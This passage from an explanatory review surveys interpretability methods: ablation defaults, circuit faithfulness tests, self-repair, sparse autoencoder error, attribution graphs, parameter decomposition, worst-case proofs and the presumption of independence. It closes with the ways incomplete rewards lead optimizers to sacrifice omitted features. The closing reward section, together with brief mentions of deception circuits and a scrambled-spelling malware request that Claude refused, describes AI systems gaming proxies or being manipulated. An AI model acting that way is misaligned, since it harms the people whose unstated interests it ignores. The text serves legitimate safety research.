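Earlier researchers had used two of these networks to grade three circuit-finding algorithms. The algorithms searched by resampling or an approximation of it, but the researchers took the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer, and the algorithms appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues graded the algorithms against the circuit required under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

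In larger language models, changing the default can reduce a circuit's score to zero. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for the documentation task by replacing omitted connections with their values on an altered prompt. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. They suspect that sensitivity grows with the number of connections ablated. If so, the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand, depend most on the default.

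### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained networks. The four were the indirect-object circuit and circuits for induction, Python documentation, and a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

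The first of three strict tests, *equivalence*, checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input. The second, *independence*, checks whether removing the circuit leaves a network whose performance is statistically unrelated to the original model's. The third, *minimality*, checks whether every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random.

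The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, without much effect on faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model, so the original researchers had clearly found edges that matter.

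The values used to replace removed parts affected the results when the team compared removing a circuit with removing random parts of the network. Under zero ablation, larger random removals did more damage relative to removing the circuit, as expected. This pattern disappeared under *token replacement*, which takes the missing values from a similar prompt with the key words changed, such as 1901 in place of 1973. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the entire model's activity did less damage than replacing only the circuit's.

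Replacing every value with those from the altered prompt produces the model's normal answer to that prompt. Replacing only the circuit's values can move the output even further from the original answer, probably because the network then has to combine activity from two different prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, particularly when the removal is done by token replacement.

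### The most favorable constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation does harm. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the model was using. *Spoofing*, which includes combining incompatible activity, inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training data. Li and Janson argue that only deletion shows how important a component is.

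Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. In symbols, if M(x) is the model's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures the difference between two predictions. There is usually no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent.

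No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant, a*. If the replacement is drawn at random, its average damage is the average over the constants it might take, and none of those does less damage than a*. Since a* also contains no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation to spoofing.

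If the a + b model's output is compared with the intact model's output instead of the correct answer, replacing b with 0 gives an average squared difference of 10, resampling b gives 2, and replacing it with the best constant, 3, gives 1. On this account, b's importance is 1, and anything above that is an effect of the replacement.

Li and Janson measured the importance of every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On this view, spoofing accounted for most of the importance that researchers would have measured with the older methods.

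The same leniency makes good results harder to interpret when researchers test a whole circuit, because an optimizer chooses the constants for the omitted parts to make the circuit perform as well as possible. If a component still matters under those conditions, that is strong evidence of its importance. But if the circuit performs well, the constants may be part of the reason. Either a better search or more helpful constants could explain why Li and Janson's circuits were smaller and had lower loss than those found with other ablations.

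### A small circuit that wasn't connected to the eye

In the examples so far, defaults changed how good a circuit looked, but in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, a default produced circuits that could not have performed the model's task. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a network whose wiring follows the anatomy of the fly's brain. It has 64 cell types and 604 connections, each covering all contacts from one cell type to another. Its creators trained it to estimate motion in visual scenes and released 50 versions. Dhawan used ten of them for this experiment.

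He looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's responses to eight clips of moving stripes. For each clip, the reduced network had to output a direction within 45° of the full model's, at between half and twice the strength, without runaway activity. A set succeeded if it met these criteria on six of the eight clips.

With all other connections set to zero, a search that added one connection at a time found no successful set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. Adding connections in order of their measured individual importance took a median of 320. When each omitted connection's signal was instead replaced with its average over time on the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections.

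In 13 of the 16 sets that succeeded in this second test, no path led from the light-sensitive cells to the network's motion output, so the kept connections could not have passed on the visual input. Hundreds of supposedly removed connections were still supplying information about the stimulus, because the averages differed from clip to clip. Someone who had run only this test might have announced a remarkably compact circuit for seeing motion.

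To address this, Dhawan took the averages from other clips, with stripes moving in three directions that he kept out of the test. Wang and colleagues had averaged over three-name sentences for much the same reason. Switching to the new averages moderately changed the effects of single connections. For the main behavior, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same under the old and new averages.

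He also tested a fast method for estimating the effect of each ablation without running it. Estimates made for zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the measured effects of replacing signals with averages from other clips, compared with 0.872 for estimates made for that replacement. Both kinds of estimate were good at identifying the most important connections. In this model, the choice of replacement mattered much less for which connections ranked highest than for how large their effects were. It mattered most for whether a small set of connections was enough on its own.

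### Why OpenAI kept mean ablation

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's 2025 work on networks with very few connections, includes a defense of mean ablation. The researchers trained models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. One task, closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges.

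They froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the general training data, not over the task's prompts. This makes the test harder in one respect, because the circuit itself has to supply whatever the task's prompts have in common, which an average over those prompts would preserve.

In early experiments, the researchers found the resampling that causal scrubbing requires much harder to pass than mean ablation. Responding to Chan and colleagues' objections to mean ablation, they argued that an unnatural average matters only if the circuit depends on the omitted nodes. It should then usually hurt performance, so it is more likely to make a good circuit look bad than a bad one look good. They also argued that arbitrary effects on the score should add noise more often than they inflate the circuit's score. To address the concern that mean ablation removes variation the model relies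 on, they checked that removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged performance.

That check reduces the last problem without eliminating it, as they acknowledge. In Chan and colleagues' example, the model uses M1 and M2, and M3 takes over when M2 stops contributing. Mean ablation could lead a researcher to identify M1 and M3 as the circuit. Removing those two would severely reduce performance because the model needs M1, so the circuit would pass the check even though it omits M2.

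The OpenAI team had a further reason to reject one of the alternatives, which takes omitted values from a paired prompt. In one task, the model must decide whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them preserves the name, and the part of the network that copies it looks irrelevant. Circuits got good scores much more easily this way, but the researchers found them unsatisfying. Under mean ablation, circuits had to include the copying step. Mean ablation was stricter than one alternative and more lenient than another, so these defaults are hard to rank on a single scale.

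### When other components compensate

Backups like M3 are a problem for any method that judges components by removing them. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who relied on this experiment alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, and might have left them out.

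In *self-repair*, later components of a model compensate for one that has been removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused it, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it in language models trained without dropout, where removing one attention layer led another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found it in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, and the later components sometimes overcorrected.

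Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not repair. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and identified one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They adjusted these neurons' signal by degrees instead of deleting it. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between the values for the true and the false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement.

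For 68 of the 81 units tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line. If later components were backups that switch on in an emergency, their contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped. Most of the 68 were "counterweights", which oppose the main signal more when it is stronger, even in the untouched model. When an ablation weakens the signal, the counterweights oppose it less, which looks like compensation. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted this account.

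The straight lines hold only between −1 and +1, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected units associated with words for truth and falsity, so real backups may exist elsewhere. But their account would explain some of the disagreement between ablation methods. Zero and mean ablation each correspond to a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers who remove the same component by different methods would therefore weaken its signal by different amounts and see different amounts of self-repair.

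### Does each ablation answer a different question?

A common reply is that no ablation is correct in itself. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation for finding only how it chooses between the two names. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Dhawan likewise treats each replacement as a separate causal question.

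This fully explains the compiled network, where both circuits are right and the only disagreement is over whether position belongs to the task. Li and Janson seem to disagree with this explanation, since they call optimal ablation the unique answer, but it is the unique answer to a question they chose, which is how well the model could have done without this component.

A default can be wrong for the question a researcher has asked, so the reply doesn't justify the fly circuits or testing nodes when the hypothesis is about edges. Anyone looking for the connections that carry motion from the eye to the output would reject a set with no path between the two, and using the averages that made such sets succeed was a mistake.

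Anyone reporting a faithfulness score also has to say how the omitted parts were treated. A score of "87% faithful" for 26 attention heads also depends on the MLPs, the set of three-name sentences and the method of averaging. Some recent work therefore tries more than one replacement for omitted parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main experiments under mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measured how the effects of fixed sets of heads changed with the replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead used mean ablation for all its experiments.

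Some findings survive a change of replacement rule. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which looks for backup heads by removing the main circuit first, ranked heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement rules. Each ranking was scored by the chance that it places a true backup above another head, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the rule, while removing the main circuit first scored between 0.941 and 0.974. Removing the main circuit first therefore affected the score far more than the choice of replacement rule did.

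Agreement between ablation rules is weaker evidence when the rules take their replacement values from the same data. Mean and resampling ablation often use the same prompts, and both preserve whatever those prompts have in common, so they can miss the same components.

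## Can an explanation account for what it leaves unexplained?

An ablation overwrites the parts of a network that an explanation omits. Researchers can instead keep those parts in the explanation and state their assumptions about them. They might put everything unexplained into an error term, or train the explanation so that any combination of the unneeded parts can be removed. They might also assume the worst case for the unexplained parts, or assume that these parts are unrelated to one another.

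### What a sparse autoencoder misses

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point in its processing of a token. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates an activation with a sum of a few *features*, which are directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. It picks them from a dictionary of many thousands. The rest is the error term:

activation = sum of features + error

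This equation holds for any autoencoder, however bad, because the error is defined as whatever the features fail to reproduce. It becomes a claim about the model only when researchers assume something about the error. Treating the error as noise means assuming it has no structure worth explaining and little effect on the model's behavior. The same activation always produces the same error, so the error can't be noise in the strict sense, and it is more useful to ask whether a simple rule could predict it.

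In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the error a sparse autoencoder leaves when it reconstructs a model's activation can often be partly predicted from the activation itself. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of text, fitted a linear rule to about 150,000 of the resulting activations and tested it on another 97,000. This rule explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar rule explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

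Autoencoders' reconstructions are about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone doesn't explain the predicted error. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1 rather than the actual figure of about 0.5.

A more hopeful explanation, which seems to be true of some of the error, is that it consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that their linear rule predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of features active at once stayed the same. In other layers it shrank a little. When they trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, the one for the nonlinear error left 59%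 of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn.

When Engels and colleagues replaced a model's real activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction, both parts of the reconstruction error contributed to the damage, each roughly in proportion to its size. They also recount a dispute over whether the damage is unusually large. An earlier researcher had found that autoencoder errors damaged the model more than random changes of the same size, but the difference disappeared when later work compared the errors with changes that point from one real activation toward another. As with the ablations in the previous section, the result depended on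 what the researchers used as a neutral replacement.

Better methods have reduced the error only a little so far. A more careful search for the best combination of features cut the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the network could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Follow-up work has looked at whether an explanation should be a flat list of single directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adapts autoencoders to hierarchies of features using matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones missed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines what happens as dictionaries grow if some features are curved surfaces instead of single directions.

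### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The size of an error term is weak evidence of whether the error matters for a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by making the error part of the circuit. Its *attribution graphs* show how a language model made by Anthropic gets from one prompt to one output, and some of their nodes represent what the method could not explain.

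The method starts by replacing the model's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced matched the original's top next-token prediction on only half of a set of test prompts.

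To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the error back at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. These changes guarantee that the patched model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features account for that output.

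In the resulting graph, arrows run from the prompt's tokens through features to the output. Each error node has arrows going out but none coming in, because the method has no account of where the error came from. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on such nodes:

- The *completeness score* looks at each node's inputs and asks what share comes from features or tokens instead of errors. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
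- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt without ending at an error node.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A, A gets 80% of its input from feature B, and B gets 80% of its input from the prompt. Errors supply the other 20% each time. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

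In one published example, a graph built with the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph of the same prompt built with transcoders that each cover a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The single-layer transcoders account for individual steps almost as well, but they tend to produce longer chains (an average of 3.7 steps against 2.3 in another example), and each extra step can introduce an error.

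People can't read the full graphs, which may have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors too. For one prompt about an acronym, shrinking the graph lowered its completeness score from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to be informative. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Readers can at least see from the error nodes that such a graph is uninformative.

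The graph includes no such warning about what freezing attention leaves out. If "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text, a model will use induction to continue a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended there, which is that "Aunt" came just before it. The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because B was marked as the correct option, but omits how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. The two scores can't detect the gap because they only compare nodes in the graph, and no node represents the choice of where to attend. The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognizes a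 famous name, and a graph of active features won't show that their inactivity mattered.

The method also assumes by default that the errors don't change, fixing each one at its value on the original prompt. If a researcher then changes a feature, the errors stay the same in the patched model but could change in the real one. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the two models agree after such a change. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause much of the mismatch in size. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several companies and research organizations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

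### Removing the unneeded parts in any combination

With *parameter decomposition*, researchers explain a network's weights instead of its activations. They split the weights into pieces that must add up to the original weights, so in principle nothing is left over. It remains uncertain which pieces the network needs for a given input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. For every piece and every input, a small extra network estimates a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

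m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 may end up anywhere between intact and absent, and one with g = 0.6 keeps at least 60% of its strength. Training penalizes any change in the network's output, and it also penalizes importance above zero. The cheapest solution is to declare a piece unneeded whenever that is safe, and the random removals expose the cases in which it isn't.

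This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Two pieces that cancel each other out, like the pair in the causal scrubbing example, can be removed together without changing the output, but not separately. Parameter decomposition therefore counts both as important.

The method worked well on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One network squeezes five features through a layer that holds only two numbers. The method could use up to 20 parts and used five, one per feature, with the right directions and lengths accurate to within 1%. Its predecessor had made the parts about 10% too short. In a larger example, the predecessor had divided one matrix into about a hundred parts, roughly one per input feature, and its creators had taken this to be how the network worked. The new method found a single part that the network used for every feature.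 The researchers now think the earlier result was a mistake, caused by having to fix in advance how many parts could be active.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from 2026, applied a successor method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The pieces did not add up to the weights exactly, so the researchers gave each matrix an extra component to hold the difference. This component is again an error term, although training pushes it to be small and unneeded. Leaving it out raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Removing the pieces judged unneeded had a larger effect, raising the loss to 2.84 when the removals were random and partial, and to 2.94 when only the pieces with some importance were kept. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it sounds, because the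 original model had already reached that loss after 11.8% of its training.

Given the prompt "The princess lost", the intact model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. The first search only required the chosen pieces to produce "her" by themselves, and it found six. The stricter search also required them to keep producing "her" under random and deliberately damaging removals of the remaining pieces, and it found 150.

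| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | With 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them all | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Remove random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Remove the most damaging amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and others that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The six even work for "The lady lost". But many other pieces make different words more likely, and the model needs further pieces to suppress them. An adversary who removes the suppressing pieces and leaves the ones they suppress can make "her" almost impossible. The six-piece explanation correctly identified what could produce the answer, but wrongly implied that everything else was irrelevant.

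An adversary given enough search steps can also defeat the full decomposition. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how strong the adversary should be.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that scaling the full method to large models would be expensive and risky. To reduce the computation, their version decomposes only what the network does on chosen inputs, such as code for styling web pages, and puts everything else into one large catch-all component. The method may also have trouble with mechanisms that are always on.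 A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that it relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, but the circuits most worth finding, such as those for deception, might be active on many.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Random or adversarial removals test only some of the values that a model's unexplained parts could take, while a proof has to cover all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of small networks into guarantees about the networks' accuracy. It describes a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values make the model perform worst.

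The researchers trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had an average accuracy of 99.92%, and the researchers found that they all worked in much the same way. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

A proof here consists of a program and a theorem. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the theorem states that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. At one extreme, the program runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and reports the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding, but it quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. At the other extreme, the program immediately returns 0, which is a valid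 but useless lower bound.

Explanations made it possible to prove something in between.

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| More of the explanation of what the paths do | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

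The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guaranteed accuracy changes. Knowing how the network divides into paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by 25 points, because the researchers' explanation was not exact and the proof had to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation differed from the network.

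For comparison with ordinary ablation, Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention head that responds to a number's position in the list. Average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by the usual standard this part is irrelevant. A short proof can't rely on that measurement. It has to allow for the possibility that small contributions push in the wrong direction whenever that would do the most harm, unless it uses extra operations to rule this out.

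The same problem becomes severe when several unexplained parts interact, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Each part may look like faint noise, but unless we know how the noise in one part relates to the noise in the next, we must assume in a proof that they reinforce each other. In one set of proofs that used an especially simple bound on the unexplained parts, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

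A proof gives a guarantee that no omitted mechanism can invalidate, at least for the inputs the theorem covers. Researchers can also use proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method works on mechanistic explanations from any source, with a tight bound indicating accuracy and a short proof indicating simplicity. An explanation can't score well by leaving out awkward parts, because omitting them loosens the bound.

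### Presuming independence

A small calculation shows what worst-case reasoning costs and what the alternative would be. Suppose X has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and Y has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean of their product is

2 × 3 + ρ × 1 × 2 = 6 + 2ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If nobody has said anything about ρ, a proof can only place the mean of XY between 4 and 8. Someone who presumes independence sets ρ to 0 and answers 6.

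Both extremes can occur. Let X be 1 or 3 and Y be 1 or 5, with each variable's two values equally likely. If the high values always occur together, XY is 15 half the time and 1 half the time, so its mean is 8. If each high value always occurs with a low one, XY is 3 or 5 with equal probability, so its mean is 4. If X and Y are independent, all four products are equally likely and their mean is 6.

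The difference matters more as such terms accumulate. Suppose a network adds up 100 products of this kind. The worst case allows any average total from 400 to 800, while independence gives 600. If each product is off by 2, up or down at random, most of the deviations cancel and the true figure typically misses 600 by about 20, so the worst-case range is far too wide. But if a shared cause pushes every product up by 2, the true figure is 800, and the presumption of independence gives a confident answer that is wrong by 200.

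In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed building a theory of explanation on this default. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, and wanted to define a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats two things as independent until an argument shows that they are related. Like McCarthy's puzzlers, it must be able to withdraw a conclusion when given new information.

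Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. A similar argument about multiples of 3 lowers it by a quarter. Further corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts. Each argument accounts for one relation between n and n + 2, and mathematicians presume that no others matter.

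It is hard to state general rules for doing this. Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a sensible estimator should have and found that no existing candidate had them all. The main problem they left open was finding an estimator that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. With the 100 products, for instance, someone could point out ten that are each 2 higher than independence implies and leave out ten others that are each 2 lower. Every statement would be true, but the estimate would rise from 600 to 620. Hiding unfavorable facts can improve an explanation that presumes independence, but not one that assumes the worst about omissions.

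*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops one requirement that would help: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An estimator that can predict that its estimate is probably too low should already have raised it. The same standard counts against treating the error of sparse autoencoders as noise. A linear rule can predict about half of that error from the activation, so the explanation leaves out information that was available in the activation.

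In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gave the program a more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs. The goal rests on the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well. Sampling is a natural baseline because it requires no understanding of the network and fails where safety researchers most need an answer. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no example. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that methods that use the model's internals estimate the probability of such rare outputs better than plain sampling does.

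The clearest success came in 2026 with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made entirely of the kind of MLP layer found in transformers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights on random inputs, without running the network. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

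The method moves through the network one layer at a time and tracks *cumulants*, statistics that extend the mean and variance to more complicated relations among several quantities. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which applies the approach to another class of problems, describes it as alternating between deduction steps, which do one part of the calculation exactly, and projection steps, which simplify the result to keep the amount of detail from growing exponentially. Joint cumulants of independent quantities are zero, so dropping the complicated ones during projection means assuming by default that the corresponding relations don't exist.

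That presumption is reasonable for wide networks with random weights, where little would make the units correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, find that the outputs of certain wide random networks are nearly independent, and propose these networks as a test case for another of the Alignment Research Center's conjectures. The conjecture is roughly that when a network has a property too striking to be a coincidence, there is an explanation short enough to check. Training gives a network such properties by creating correlations. The center has reported progress on trained networks with two layers. For larger networks, someone still has to find the correlations that matter before presuming that the others are zero.

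## What does a reward function say about the features it omits?

Researchers who test a circuit can choose how to treat the parts it omits, for example by setting them to zero or to an average. Designers of a reward function have much less choice, because a feature that doesn't appear in the function can't change the score. Reiter could treat a missing database entry as unknown, but a standard reward function can't treat an omitted feature that way.

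*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such *side effect*. The paper notes a resemblance to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. In reward design, the difficulty is stating everything that an action should leave unchanged.

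### A weight of zero

Many reward functions are weighted sums of features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Leaving a feature out has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 0.01 points for each second it takes. Walking around a vase in its path takes three extra seconds, so breaking the vase scores 0.03 points higher. The difference is the same whether the vase came from a supermarket or a museum. A weight of zero means any amount of the omitted feature is worth giving up for any gain in the others, however small.

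Zero is also a poor way to express ignorance. A designer who doesn't know whether the owner likes the vase might think the right penalty for breaking it is equally likely to be 0 or 5 points, which makes the expected penalty 2.5. Zero would be right only if the possible harms and benefits balanced out. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of a room tends to reflect what people want.

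### When indifference does harm

A robot that is indifferent to the vase won't damage it if the vase stands in a corner where the robot has no reason to go. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives general conditions under which an incomplete reward leads to harm.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's *proxy reward*, the reward written down for it, depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the room the constraint allows, leaving less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the best attainable score.

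Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward function includes, and score higher. The minimum might still be tolerable.

The main theorem states when omitting attributes is disastrous. For any value u, however low, the robot ends up in states worth no more than u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the designer included. This holds exactly when, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a *compact* set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically produce this condition, because each further gain in an included attribute adds less value while the sacrifice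 it requires removes more.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a clinic has 10 hours of staff time to divide between seeing patients (a) and sterilizing instruments (b), so a + b = 10. The true value is ln a + ln b, but the reward counts only a.

| Hours with patients (a) | Hours sterilizing (b) | True value (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
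| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The true value also rises until the hours are equal, so someone who checked the results early on would have concluded that the reward was working. The true value then falls, without limit as b approaches 0. An extra hour with patients adds value at a rate of 1/a and removes it at a rate of 1/b, so it raises the true value only while a is smaller than b.

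Both of the theorem's main requirements matter here. If a regulation required at least one hour of sterilizing, optimizing the proxy would still reduce the value, but it would stop at a = 9 and the value could not fall below 2.20.

If a and b did not compete, there would be no loss. Suppose doctors can spend at most 5 hours with patients, while a separate worker spends 5 hours sterilizing regardless of what the doctors do. Raising a from 2 to 5 then leaves b unchanged, and the true value rises from 2.30 to 3.22, the best possible. The reward still puts zero weight on b, so it doesn't protect b, but maximizing the reward gives no reason to reduce b.

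Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of these attributes eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start, whichever two it includes.

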